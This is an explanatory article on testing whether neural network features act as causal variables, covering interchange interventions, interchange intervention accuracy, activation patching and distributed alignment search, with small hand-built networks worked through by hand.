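# Neural network features as causal variables, tested by swapping activations between inputs

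## What does it mean to call a feature of a network a causal variable?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. Interpretability research tries to explain these steps in human terms. Its basic unit is the feature, a part of the network's internal state that stands for something a person could name, such as the gender of a noun or the sum of two digits. Researchers use the word loosely, and the theory of causal abstraction is one way to make it exact. An investigator first writes a small program, called the high-level model, that might describe how the network solves its task. A feature is then the part of the internal state that plays the role of one variable in that program. To test whether a part plays that role, the investigator changes it and checks whether the output changes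 as the program predicts.

A neural network is a closed, deterministic system, and anyone with a copy can trace every operation in it. But as the Stanford AI Lab notes in a plain-language introduction to causal abstraction, this complete causal account does not answer the questions people actually have, such as whether the network treats all groups fairly or can handle a particular kind of input. Answering them requires a description with fewer and larger parts, which is useful only if it is true of the network.

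### Activations, directions and subspaces

Given an input, each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. A layer with 500 neurons turns each input into 500 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point, or vector, in a 500-dimensional space.

The neurons supply one set of axes for the space, but any other set of axes would describe the same points. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations 3 and 1. The activation is (3 + 1)/√2, or about 2.83, along the diagonal that weights both neurons equally, and (3 − 1)/√2, or about 1.41, along the diagonal that subtracts the second neuron from the first. The pair (2.83, 1.41) on these diagonal axes locates the same point as (3, 1) on the neuron axes. Setting the activation along the first diagonal to 0 and leaving the second unchanged gives neuron activations of (1, −1), so both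 neurons change even though only one direction did.

A subspace consists of one or more directions in activation space and all their combinations. Changing the activations in a subspace moves the activation vector only along those directions. A single neuron is the special case of one direction that lies along an axis. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to represent each concept with its own neuron, so a claim about a feature is often a claim about a subspace.

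Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token's position. Each layer computes a result from these vectors and adds it back to them. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones through these sums, so the residual stream at a chosen layer and position is a natural place to look for a causal variable.

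### Programs and networks as causal models

Comparing a program with a network requires a form that can represent both. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the causal model. A causal model consists of a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. Running the model means setting the inputs and applying the mechanisms in order. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so the variable keeps that value whatever the values of its parents, and everything downstream is computed using the new value.

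The standard illustration is the hierarchical equality task, in which the answer for two pairs of objects is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one matches. Two triangles followed by two squares get "true", as do a triangle and a square followed by a circle and a star. Two triangles followed by a square and a circle get "false". The psychologist David Premack introduced a version in 1983 as a test of abstract thought, because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees pass it, but pigeons so far have not. Some researchers held that success requires a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would fail to generalise on such tasks.

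One program for the task suggests itself. Call the four objects A1 to A4 and the answer C:

- B1 = whether A1 equals A2
- B2 = whether A3 equals A4
- C = whether B1 equals B2

Suppose the four objects are two triangles, a square and a circle. Then B1 is true, B2 is false, and C is false. If we intervene to set B2 to true without changing the objects, C becomes true. Because C only compares B1 with B2, flipping B2 flips C on every possible input. A claim that a network has a feature corresponding to B2 must satisfy the same kind of strong prediction.

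A network is a causal model too. Its variables are its neurons, and the mechanism of each neuron is the weighted sum and non-linear function that produce its activation. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small one by hand for this task, with a single number, 0 or 1, for each object. The four neurons of the first hidden layer compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x3), where ReLU keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into 0. The first two neurons are therefore both 0 when the first pair matches, and exactly one of them is 1 when it does not. The other two do the same for the second pair. A further layer combines them. Following the formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give for a larger version of the network, write p for |x1 − x2| and q for |x3 − x4|. The output is then

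ReLU( |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q ),

and an output of 0 counts as "true". If both pairs match, every term is 0. If neither does, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. If exactly one pair matches, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which counts as "false".

In this network, the third and fourth neurons together are B2. When the input is (1, 1, 1, 0), only the first pair matches, and the output is 0.01. Fixing the third and fourth neurons to 0, the values they take whenever the second pair matches, lowers the output to 0. This changes the answer from "false" to "true", as fixing B2 does in the program. Trained networks seldom have such a clear match between neurons and variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that had learned the task from examples, in which researchers found no set of neurons that played these roles but did find suitable directions after rotating the axes of a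 hidden layer.

### What a classifier can read and what the network uses

The older way to look for a feature is to train a probe. The investigator runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at one place in the network, and labels each record with the property of interest (say, whether the second pair matches). The investigator then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations, and tests it on records left out of the training to see whether it has found a real pattern.

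The information that activations h carry about a property Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. Harding explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a probe's expected loss cannot fall below H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that the activations carry the information. For example, if Z is whether an input has a matching second pair, and half the inputs do, then H(Z) is one bit, and an expected loss of 0.1 bits proves that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about Z.

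A probe can recover a value from a neuron that has no effect on the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small network that adds three digits, i, j and k. The first of its three hidden neurons holds i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third k. The output copies the second neuron and gives the other two a weight of zero. On the input (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Overwriting the first neuron with 9 leaves the output at 6. Yet a probe reads i + j from that neuron without error, so an investigator who relied on the probe alone might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two digits and then the third.

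The same can happen with equality. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the hierarchical task in which one variable always correctly records whether the first pair matches, while a second variable computes the whole answer directly from the four objects. The output copies the second variable. This circuit gives the same answers as the program with B1 and B2 on every input, but changing its first variable alone doesn't affect the answer.

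Another weakness of probes is that the probe may compute the feature itself. Whether A3 equals A4 depends only on the inputs, so the information is already present in the input layer, and a flexible enough classifier could learn to compare the two objects. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, mention this difficulty of telling what the probe has learned from what the network has. A common remedy is to allow only linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations. If each input is coded as 0 or 1, no weighted sum of the two separates matching pairs from mismatched ones, so when a linear probe succeeds at a later layer, the earlier layers must have done some of the comparing. This is evidence about how the feature arose, but it doesn't show whether anything later depends on the feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation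 Hypothesis* (2026) accordingly treats the formation of a representation and its use as separate claims.

It is also not enough to know that a part of the network matters. Attribution methods score each neuron by its contribution to the output, which makes the score causal in a way that a probe's accuracy is not. Geiger and Lu's paper has a counterexample for these methods too, a network that adds four digits, with one hidden neuron for the sum of the first two and another for the sum of the last two. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), integrated gradients, a well-known attribution method, gives both neurons a score of 7. The scores are correct, but they don't distinguish the two neurons. Calling a neuron the variable "sum of the first two digits" is a claim about both what it carries and what the rest of the network does with it.

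### Three conditions for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when an inner state represents something rather than merely correlating with it. Geiger, Harding and Icard take three conditions for representation from Harding's paper. Relative to a given task, a part of a system represents a property if the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the part can misrepresent the property.

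In the program, B2 trivially meets the information condition, since its value on every normal run indicates whether the last two objects match. A network meets the condition if a probe can recover whether they match from a specific set of neurons or a specific subspace.

It is harder to establish that a network uses the information. In the program, the mechanism of C shows that B2 is used, because it takes B2 as an argument. For a network, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces the information about the property, relative to every plausible way of reading it, while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged. If performance on the task then falls, the network was using the information. Such an intervention is difficult because the same activations usually carry information about several properties. Her example is a language model that fills in the verb in "The man with the children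 [MASK] at us". Its activations may hold both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence, and an intervention meant for one could damage the other. In hierarchical equality, B1 and B2 may share neurons, and an edit that scrambles both will lower performance without showing whether the network uses B2 in particular. The high-level model therefore provides a stricter test, in which flipping B2 while keeping B1 intact must flip the answer.

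A variable can misrepresent the objects. Suppose the last two objects match but someone sets B2 to false. B2 then has the wrong value, and if B1 has the right one, the answer is wrong too. The same thing could happen in a trained network without any intervention. Two different objects might put the network into the state it normally enters for matching ones, and it would then give the wrong answer. A natural explanation is that the network misrepresented the pair as equal.

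The causal facts about a network do not by themselves settle whether it has misrepresented something. As Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge, for any such network one could write a rival program whose second variable agrees with B2 except on the troublesome input, where it takes the network's mistaken value. The rival fits the network perfectly, and under it the network misrepresents nothing. To call the value an error, one has to prefer the simpler program even though it is slightly less accurate. They suggest two reasons for doing so: the larger system around the network may treat the answer as a mistake and push towards correcting it, or simpler programs may be more useful for prediction.

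*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's third condition, on misrepresentation, arguing that a test for representation doesn't need it because representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. The paper also objects that tying the conditions to a task makes them less general, because what counts as a representation of number in one task need not count in another. Harding ties them to a task deliberately, and she offers them as building blocks for a theory without claiming that they are necessary and sufficient. The dispute over misrepresentation matters less for experiments on networks, which bear mostly on information and use.

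### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a network might represent a concept as a direction rather than a single neuron dates to the connectionists of the 1980s. Paul Smolensky argued in 1986 that networks represent concepts as linear structures spread over many units, and other work from that time found that training tends to produce overlapping codes of this kind.

The theory of abstraction came from separate work. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, asked when a model with a few large variables is faithful to a model with many small ones. In one of their examples, 99 voters respond to two advertisements, and the coarser model replaces the individual votes with the totals of three groups of 33. This works as long as the only interventions are on the advertisements. If someone fixes only voter 3's vote, it is unclear how to change the coarser model to match. Merging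 variables can also destroy causal information. For example, a model should not replace three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. The strictest notion they define, constructive abstraction, sorts the small variables into separate groups and assigns each group to one large variable.

Meanwhile, experiments on language models were moving from probes to interventions. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13. To find which neurons carried the effect, they ran the model on the original sentence but set chosen neurons to the values those neurons take on the altered one. Much of the effect passed through a small part of the network.

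Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, looked for a specific variable in BERT, an early language model. In their task, negation reverses entailment, so "dance" entails "move" but "not move" entails "not dance". A short program can solve the task by storing the relation between the two words in a variable, *lexrel*, and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". Probes gave results consistent with BERT storing *lexrel* but could not show that BERT used it. On large subsets of the data, intervening on BERT's activations had the same effect on the output as changing *lexrel* in the program.

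Geiger, Lu and their co-authors combined the two lines of work in 2021. They defined success as constructive abstraction. In their method, a researcher writes a causal model that might explain the network's behaviour, searches for an alignment between the model's variables and parts of the network, and tests the alignment with interchange interventions, which copy activations from the run on one input into the run on another.

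## How does swapping activations test the claim, and what does the score measure?

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The investigator runs the model on the source and records the value of one part of the computation, then runs the model on the base with that part fixed at the recorded value and observes the output. The procedure is the same for a program and for a network, because both are causal models.

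The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a program that adds three digits. The program adds the first two, stores the result in a variable S1, and then adds the third. The base input (1, 3, 5) gives 9 and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives 15. On the source, S1 is 4 + 5 = 9, so running the program on the base with S1 fixed at 9 gives 9 + 5 = 14. Suppose a network also adds three digits, and an investigator suspects that one of its hidden neurons plays the role of S1. If so, copying that neuron's activation from the source run into the base run should make the network output 14. Neither input sums to 14, so the network can't produce that output by giving its original answer for the base or its answer for the source.

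Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, write the test as an equation. In a simplified notation, let M[V←s](b) be the output of a model M on the base b when the variable V has the value it takes on the source s. Let H be the program, N the network, and Π(V) the part of the network that the investigator has aligned with V. The swap succeeds if

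H[V←s](b) = κ( N[Π(V)←s](b) ).

The function κ turns the network's raw output into one of the program's answers. For a classifier that outputs a probability for each class, κ picks the most probable class.

### A swap worked by hand

The network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built for hierarchical equality is small enough to work through by hand. In its first hidden layer, neurons 1 and 2 compare the first pair of objects, and neurons 3 and 4 compare the second pair. p and q again stand for the mismatch in the first and second pair. The second hidden layer holds ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output neuron applies ReLU to the sum of these four numbers, weighted by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. As before, an output of 0 counts as "true".

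In one example, the base input is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0, 0, 0). The swap copies the activations of the first two neurons in the first hidden layer, which are aligned with B1, from the source run into the base run.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | false |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | false |
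| Base, with neurons 1 and 2 from the source | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | true |

In the program, the base makes B1 true and B2 false, and the source makes B1 false. If we run the program on the base but set B1 to false, B1 and B2 are both false, so they are equal and C is true. The network also answers "true", even though each input on its own gets the answer "false".

The source (0, 1, 0, 0) would have worked equally well. The values in its first pair also differ, but the second is the larger one, so the first two neurons hold (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). Copying them gives (0, 1, 0, 1) in the first hidden layer, the second hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 1) as before, and the answer is again "true". The investigator doesn't need to know beforehand that the network has two ways of coding a mismatch, because running the source produces a suitable code.

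### From single swaps to a score

One successful swap is weak evidence, particularly when there are only two possible answers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed. For a set X of possible inputs,

IIA = (1 / |X|²) · Σ 1[ H[V←s](b) = κ( N[Π(V)←s](b) ) ],

where the sum runs over every base b and every source s in X, and 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 if it doesn't. The order matters, since putting a piece of s into b is a different experiment from putting a piece of b into s.

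The hand-built network has 16 possible inputs, so it has 256 ordered pairs. Copying neurons 1 and 2 succeeds on all of them. After the copy, p comes from the source and q from the base, and the output is 0 exactly when p and q are equal, which is also when the program answers "true". The IIA for B1 is therefore 1, and by symmetry so is the IIA for B2.

In 16 of the 256 pairs, the base and the source are the same input. Copying a value onto itself changes nothing, so these pairs only check that the network and the program give the same ordinary answer. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA restricted to such pairs is just accuracy on the task, with the program's answers as the standard. The other 240 pairs test the inside of the network.

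A network can do its task perfectly and still fail some of these tests. The 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives an example of a network that computes conjunction, so it should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. One hidden neuron holds 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2, the other holds 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2, and the network outputs "true" if the sum of the two is more than 1. On (1, 1) the sum is 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05. On the other three inputs it is at most 0.55, so the network is right on all four.

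We compare the network with a program that copies the first input into V1 and the second into V2, then checks that both are true. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and we copy the first hidden neuron's value from the source to the base. In the program, V1 becomes true from the source and V2 stays true from the base, so the answer is "true". In the network, the neurons hold 0.45 and 0.5, which sum to 0.95, so the answer is "false". With 16 pairs for each of the two neurons, there are 32 swaps, of which 6 fail, so the IIA is 81.25%.

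The swap fails because the first neuron, which should depend on x1 alone, also depends slightly on x2. When x1 is 1, the neuron is 0.5 if x2 is also 1 and 0.45 if x2 is 0, and the threshold is close enough for this difference to matter. Ordinary testing can't detect the problem because both neurons' values always come from the same input. Geiger and his co-authors then use interchange intervention training, which adjusts the weights so that the network's output after a swap moves closer to the program's. A single training step based on the failed swap raises the IIA to 100% without changing the network's answers to the four ordinary inputs.

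### What a perfect score establishes

A perfect score is meant to show that the program is a constructive abstraction of the network. Constructive abstraction requires an alignment that sorts the neurons into separate groups, one for each variable of the program and one for neurons that correspond to no variable. The alignment also needs a map for each variable that translates its group's activations into a value of the variable.

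In the hand-built network, each of the four input neurons is assigned to one object, neurons 1 and 2 of the first hidden layer to B1, neurons 3 and 4 to B2, and the output neuron to C. The four neurons of the second hidden layer are not assigned to anything. The map for B1 gives "true" if neurons 1 and 2 are equal and "false" if they differ. The map for C gives "true" if the output is 0 or less. Both maps discard information, including, in the case of B1, which of the two objects had the larger number.

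With an alignment in place, there are two ways to predict what an intervention does. An investigator can fix some groups of neurons, run the network, and translate the result into the program's variables, or can translate the intervention first and run the program under it. The program is a constructive abstraction of the network if both routes always lead to the same values:

τ( Run(N_i) ) = Run( H_ω(i) ).

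Here, i is an intervention on groups of neurons, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the program, and τ applies the maps to the network's whole state. The condition covers every variable in the program, whereas IIA compares only the outputs.

The 2022 paper closes this gap by testing one variable at a time. It reduces the program to its inputs, its output and the single variable V, with everything else absorbed into the mechanisms. If IIA is 1 over all pairs, the reduced program abstracts the network. Showing the same for a program with both B1 and B2 also requires swapping both at once, from two different sources. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues count these cases for a larger hand-built network in which each object is one of three shapes. Its 81 inputs make 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. They supply code that confirms the abstraction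 relation for this network.

In general, double swaps can catch failures that single swaps miss. For example, a network might keep an extra record of its input and answer "false" whenever the parts for B1 and B2 both disagree with that record. Swapping one part can produce only one disagreement, so all single swaps succeed. A double swap can produce two, and the network then answers "false" even where the program answers "true". The small network has no extra record, because everything its later neurons receive passes through the four neurons of the first hidden layer.

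Checking every pair becomes impossible as the number of possible inputs grows. With 100 different objects instead of two, hierarchical equality has 100 million inputs and 10 quadrillion ordered pairs, and there are far more pairs of ordinary sentences. Researchers therefore estimate IIA from a random sample. If 1,000 randomly drawn pairs all succeed, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all pairs fail, though in the 100-object example that could still be about 30 trillion pairs.

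The failures may also have something in common. Suppose the network mishandles every base whose first pair is two copies of one particular object. Only one base in 10,000 is like this, so a sample of 1,000 pairs has about a 90% chance of containing none. Yet the program would predict the network's behaviour poorly on inputs full of that object. A perfect score on a sample supports a claim about pairs drawn in the same way, but gives no direct evidence about other kinds of input.

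### How the choice of pairs changes the score

If the inputs to hierarchical equality are 0s and 1s drawn uniformly, a part of the network that does nothing still gets an IIA of 50%. Copying its activations from the source to the base doesn't change the network's answer, and the program also predicts no change when B1 has the same value in both inputs, which happens in half of all pairs. An IIA of 50% is therefore not evidence of a causal variable.

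An inert part's score depends on the task and on how the investigator draws the inputs. If the first pair matches with probability m, an inert part scores m² + (1 − m)². With three shapes drawn at random, m is 1/3 and the score is about 56%. With 100 objects, m is 0.01 and the score is 98%, because almost every first pair differs and the program almost never predicts a change. The investigator can bring this baseline back to 50% by making half of the first pairs match. In the three-digit addition task, an inert part scores only 6.7% on random digits, because the program predicts no change only if the first two digits have the same sum in both inputs. A score of 60% would therefore be far above the baseline in the addition task, but only a little above it in hierarchical equality with three shapes.

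The pairs also have to rule out wrong alignments other than an inert part. Copying too much can produce the predicted answer, as can copying the part that belongs to the other variable. The next table shows the result for the hand-built network when the program swaps B1 and the investigator copies one of four things. With uniform inputs, each kind of pair makes up a quarter of the total.

| Kind of pair | Inert part | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neurons 3 and 4 | All four neurons |
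|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 the same in base and source | right | right | right | right |
| Only B1 differs | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Only B2 differs | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Both differ | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Score over all pairs | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Only a mixture of pairs separates the correct alignment from all three rivals. Pairs in which only B1 differs isolate that variable, but copying the entire layer also scores 100% on them, because it replaces the base's answer with the source's, as the program predicts. On pairs in which both variables differ, neurons 3 and 4 score 100% as a candidate for B1, although they carry B2. Flipping either variable flips the answer, so the output doesn't reveal which one the copy flipped.

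The definition of the score should therefore include how the pairs are chosen. *Causal Abstraction* defines IIA as an average over a probability distribution on interventions, such as the uniform distribution over all pairs. Two published scores are comparable only if their distributions are similar or if the papers report the score an inert part would have received under each distribution.

### Why the copied values come from real inputs

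Setting a neuron to zero or adding random noise to it is simpler than copying its value from another run. These interventions show whether the neuron matters, but it is often unclear which value of the high-level variable they correspond to, and without that value the program makes no prediction.

In the hand-built network, zero happens to be meaningful, because setting neurons 1 and 2 to zero makes B1 true. On the base (1, 1, 0, 1), however, both neurons are already at zero, so zeroing them has no effect. An investigator who tried only this might conclude that they are irrelevant to the answer, but copying their values from (1, 0, 0, 0) flips it. Another network might represent a match by 3 and a mismatch by 5, in which case none of its inputs would produce a zero.

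The small network also shows the problem with values that never occur. Neurons 1 and 2 are never both 1 on an ordinary input. If an investigator forces them both to 1, the map for B1, which checks whether the two are equal, translates this state as a match. But the later layers receive p = 2, and if the second pair matches, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which counts as "false", the same response the network gives to a mismatch. It would be odd to count this against the alignment, since the state (1, 1) has no meaning in the network's normal operation.

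Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by building the maps from actual runs. For each input, they run the network and the program, and pair the activations of each group with the value of the matching variable. Activations that no input produces get no translation, and the test doesn't use them. If the construction fails, the group's activations don't determine the variable's value. For example, neuron 1 is 0 both when the first two inputs are (0, 0), which match, and when they are (0, 1), which don't, so no map can recover B1 from neuron 1 alone. Copying only that neuron gives an IIA of 68.75%, which is higher than the score of an inert part but well below the score for the pair.

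Each value copied from a real input occurs in some normal run, but the combination of copied and original values may not. The worked example avoids this problem because the combined state, (1, 0, 0, 1), is also the first hidden layer for the ordinary input (1, 0, 0, 1). In the conjunction network, no input produces 0.45 and 0.5 together. A failure on this combination still counts against the claim, unlike a failure on the state (1, 1), because 0.45 and 0.5 each have a settled translation, that V1 is true and that V2 is true. If the first neuron played the role of V1, the rest of the network would use it in the same way whatever the other neuron's value. Successes on unnatural combinations raise a harder problem, since a swap might work by activating a mechanism that normal inputs don't activate.

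### Activation patching

Researchers who study language models often call the same operation activation patching, and sometimes resampling ablation. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat these as names for interchange interventions on neural networks. The gender-bias experiment on GPT-2 was also an interchange intervention, with the sentence about the nurse as the base and the sentence about the man as the source.

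The two experiments use the operation to answer different questions. In the GPT-2 experiment, Vig and colleagues wanted to know how much of the effect of changing the noun passed through a given set of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* describes such a study as having a high-level model with three variables in a chain: the input, a mediator, and the output. The model doesn't specify what the mediator represents, so an investigator who finds a strong effect learns where to look. The test for B1 checks for a specific answer on every pair, including pairs where the swap should not change the network's answer. Neurons that carried the whole input forward would appear to be an excellent mediator but would score only 50% when tested as B1.

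Patching studies also tend to use graded measures, such as the change in the difference between the scores a model gives to two candidate words. IIA records only whether the final answer matches the prediction, so a swap that moves the output most of the way counts as a failure. Geiger and colleagues place both kinds of measure within a general notion of approximate abstraction, which requires choosing a way to compare outcomes, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarise the comparisons. IIA compares outcomes as equal or unequal and takes the average. A stricter alternative in the literature takes the largest discrepancy, so the conjunction network's 26 successes would not offset even one of its 6 failures.

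A copied value can itself come from a run that already contains a swap. Path patching uses this to isolate the effect that travels along one route through a network. In the hand-built network, copying neurons 1 and 2 changed the second and third neurons of the second hidden layer, taking it from (0, 1, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 1, 1). Copying only the new value of the second neuron into a fresh run on the base gives (0, 0, 0, 1). The weighted sum is then −0.99, and the answer is "true". Copying only the new value of the third gives (0, 1, 1, 1), a sum of −0.98, and again "true". On this base, either route from B1 to the output is enough to flip the answer, although the program has only one link from B1 to C.

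## How does distributed alignment search find a variable spread over many neurons?

The interchange test requires an alignment, which training a network doesn't provide. Researchers first looked for alignments by trying out sets of neurons, but this approach has two limits.

One problem is that there are too many sets of neurons to test. A layer of 32 neurons contains 601,080,390 different sets of 16. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate that testing all of them on hierarchical equality would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. For sets of 32 in one of BERT's 768-number vectors, they estimate 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. In practice they tested only blocks of neighbouring neurons, 32 blocks in the small network and 5 in each layer of BERT, but the neurons in the best set may not be neighbours.

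Faster computers would not remove the other limit, which is the assumption that each variable has neurons of its own. The same paper illustrates the problem with another small network for conjunction. It has two hidden neurons,

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2,

and outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. The four possible inputs give sums of 0, 0.60, 1.28 and 1.88, so every answer is right. Suppose we again compare the network with a program that copies x1 into V1 and x2 into V2. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy the first neuron. The sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false" where the program answers "true". Over all 32 single-neuron swaps, two fail, and the IIA is 93.75%.

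But 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so this hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. Rotating it back puts x1 and x2 on separate coordinates, and swapping those coordinates succeeds in all 32 cases. A search over individual neurons would miss this perfect alignment because each coordinate combines both neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such axes by searching over rotations instead of sets of neurons. It finds the rotation by gradient descent, the method of many small corrections that is also used to train networks.

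### Swapping a direction instead of a neuron

DAS uses a modified swap called a distributed interchange intervention. The investigator expresses the activations in new coordinates, replaces some of those coordinates with their values from the source run, and converts the result back into neuron activations.

For example, a layer with two neurons might have activations (1, 2) on the base and (3, 1) on the source. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the base's coordinate is 0.6·1 + 0.8·2 = 2.2 and the source's is 0.6·3 + 0.8·1 = 2.6. To match the source's coordinate, the swap adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32) to the base's activations, which become (1.24, 2.32). The base's coordinate along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), stays at 0.4.

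Neither neuron ends up with a value from either run. The second neuron rises from 2 to 2.32, although its value on the source is 1. The coordinate 2.6 does come from a real run.

For a subspace of k dimensions in a layer of d neurons, the formula is

h_new = Rᵀ( (I − P) R h_base + P R h_source ).

- h_base and h_source are the layer's activations on the two inputs, each a list of d numbers.
- R is a d × d matrix whose rows are the new axes, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. R h is the list of coordinates of h on those axes.
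- P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so I − P keeps the other d − k coordinates.
- Rᵀ is the transpose of R. It undoes the rotation, because RᵀR = I.

In the worked case, the rows of R are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and k is 1. R rotates the base to (2.2, 0.4) and the source to (2.6, −1.8). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (2.6, 0.4), which Rᵀ rotates back to (1.24, 2.32).

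If R is the identity, the formula copies the first k neurons. Swapping neurons is therefore a special case of swapping a subspace, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out. If k equals d, the formula copies the whole layer.

The axes must have length 1. If the axis were (1.2, 1.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8), the difference between the coordinates would double, and so would the length of the vector it multiplies, so the base would move four times as far as it should. Implementations therefore keep R orthogonal throughout training.

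Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use a shorter form of the same swap. If U is the matrix of the first k rows of R, then

h_new = h_base + UᵀU (h_source − h_base).

The other d − k rows have dropped out, so DAS doesn't need to learn them. For a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-number vector, this leaves 2 × 512 = 1,024 numbers to learn instead of 512 × 512 = 262,144. *RAVEL* (2024) and *MIB* (2025), two benchmarks for interpretability methods, both train DAS this way.

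### Learning the rotation

The researcher first chooses a layer, a token position and a dimension k, and initializes a rotation R at random. The procedure then repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a base and a source, and run the high-level model on the base with the variable fixed at its value on the source. The answer is the label for this pair. In hierarchical equality, suppose the base is two triangles, a square and a circle, and the first two objects of the source differ. Swapping B1 makes it false, B2 is already false, and the label is "true".
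2. Run the network on both inputs and record h_base and h_source at the chosen place.
3. Rotate both vectors, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
4. Put h_new in place of h_base and run the rest of the network.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. A probability of 0.2 costs 1.61 and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11.
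6. Adjust R slightly to lower the loss. The weights of the network and the high-level model stay fixed.

When the loss stops falling, the investigator measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

Training uses cross-entropy instead of IIA itself because IIA can stay the same while the direction improves, as the conjunction network shows. With two neurons, a rotation is a single angle, so we can try several directions for V1 and count successful swaps over the 16 pairs. At 0°, the first neuron's own axis, 15 swaps succeed. At 10° the count is still 15, but the sum in the one failing swap has risen from 1.54 to 1.74, closer to the threshold of 1.8. This change improves a loss based on probabilities but leaves IIA unchanged. At 20° all 16 swaps succeed. At 45° only 12 do, because that direction carries the whole sum h1 + h2, so the network gives the source's answer.

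Every angle between about 14° and 23° scores 16 out of 16 in this network. More than one direction can therefore have a perfect IIA, and which one training finds depends on the loss.

Training takes little compute compared with a search over sets of neurons. For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues used 640,000 training pairs and needed less than ten minutes on one graphics card. The outcome can depend on the random starting rotation, so they trained three times and reported the best run.

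Testing on new pairs matters because a rotation has many adjustable numbers. The 2023 paper tracks accuracy on both training and test pairs, but the scores in its main results are for training pairs. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which studies arithmetic on text and images, uses a stricter procedure. It divides the examples into training, validation and test sets before forming pairs within each set, so that the same example can't appear in both a training pair and a test pair.

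*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search that failed this test. The search looked for the carry variable in four-digit arithmetic, using a variant of DAS trained on 1,024 pairs for each of two versions of a language model. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the exact predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. The models may still have a carry variable, because the search covered limited places in the network and a thousand pairs are few for choosing more than 2,000 directions.

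### Several variables in one layer

Hierarchical equality has two intermediate variables, and both may sit in the same layer. DAS then gives each variable its own block of rotated coordinates. In a layer of 16 neurons, for example, the first four coordinates could go to B1, the next four to B2, and the remaining eight to neither. With P1 and P2 selecting the two blocks, a swap from two sources is

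h_new = Rᵀ( (I − P1 − P2) R h_base + P1 R h_source1 + P2 R h_source2 ).

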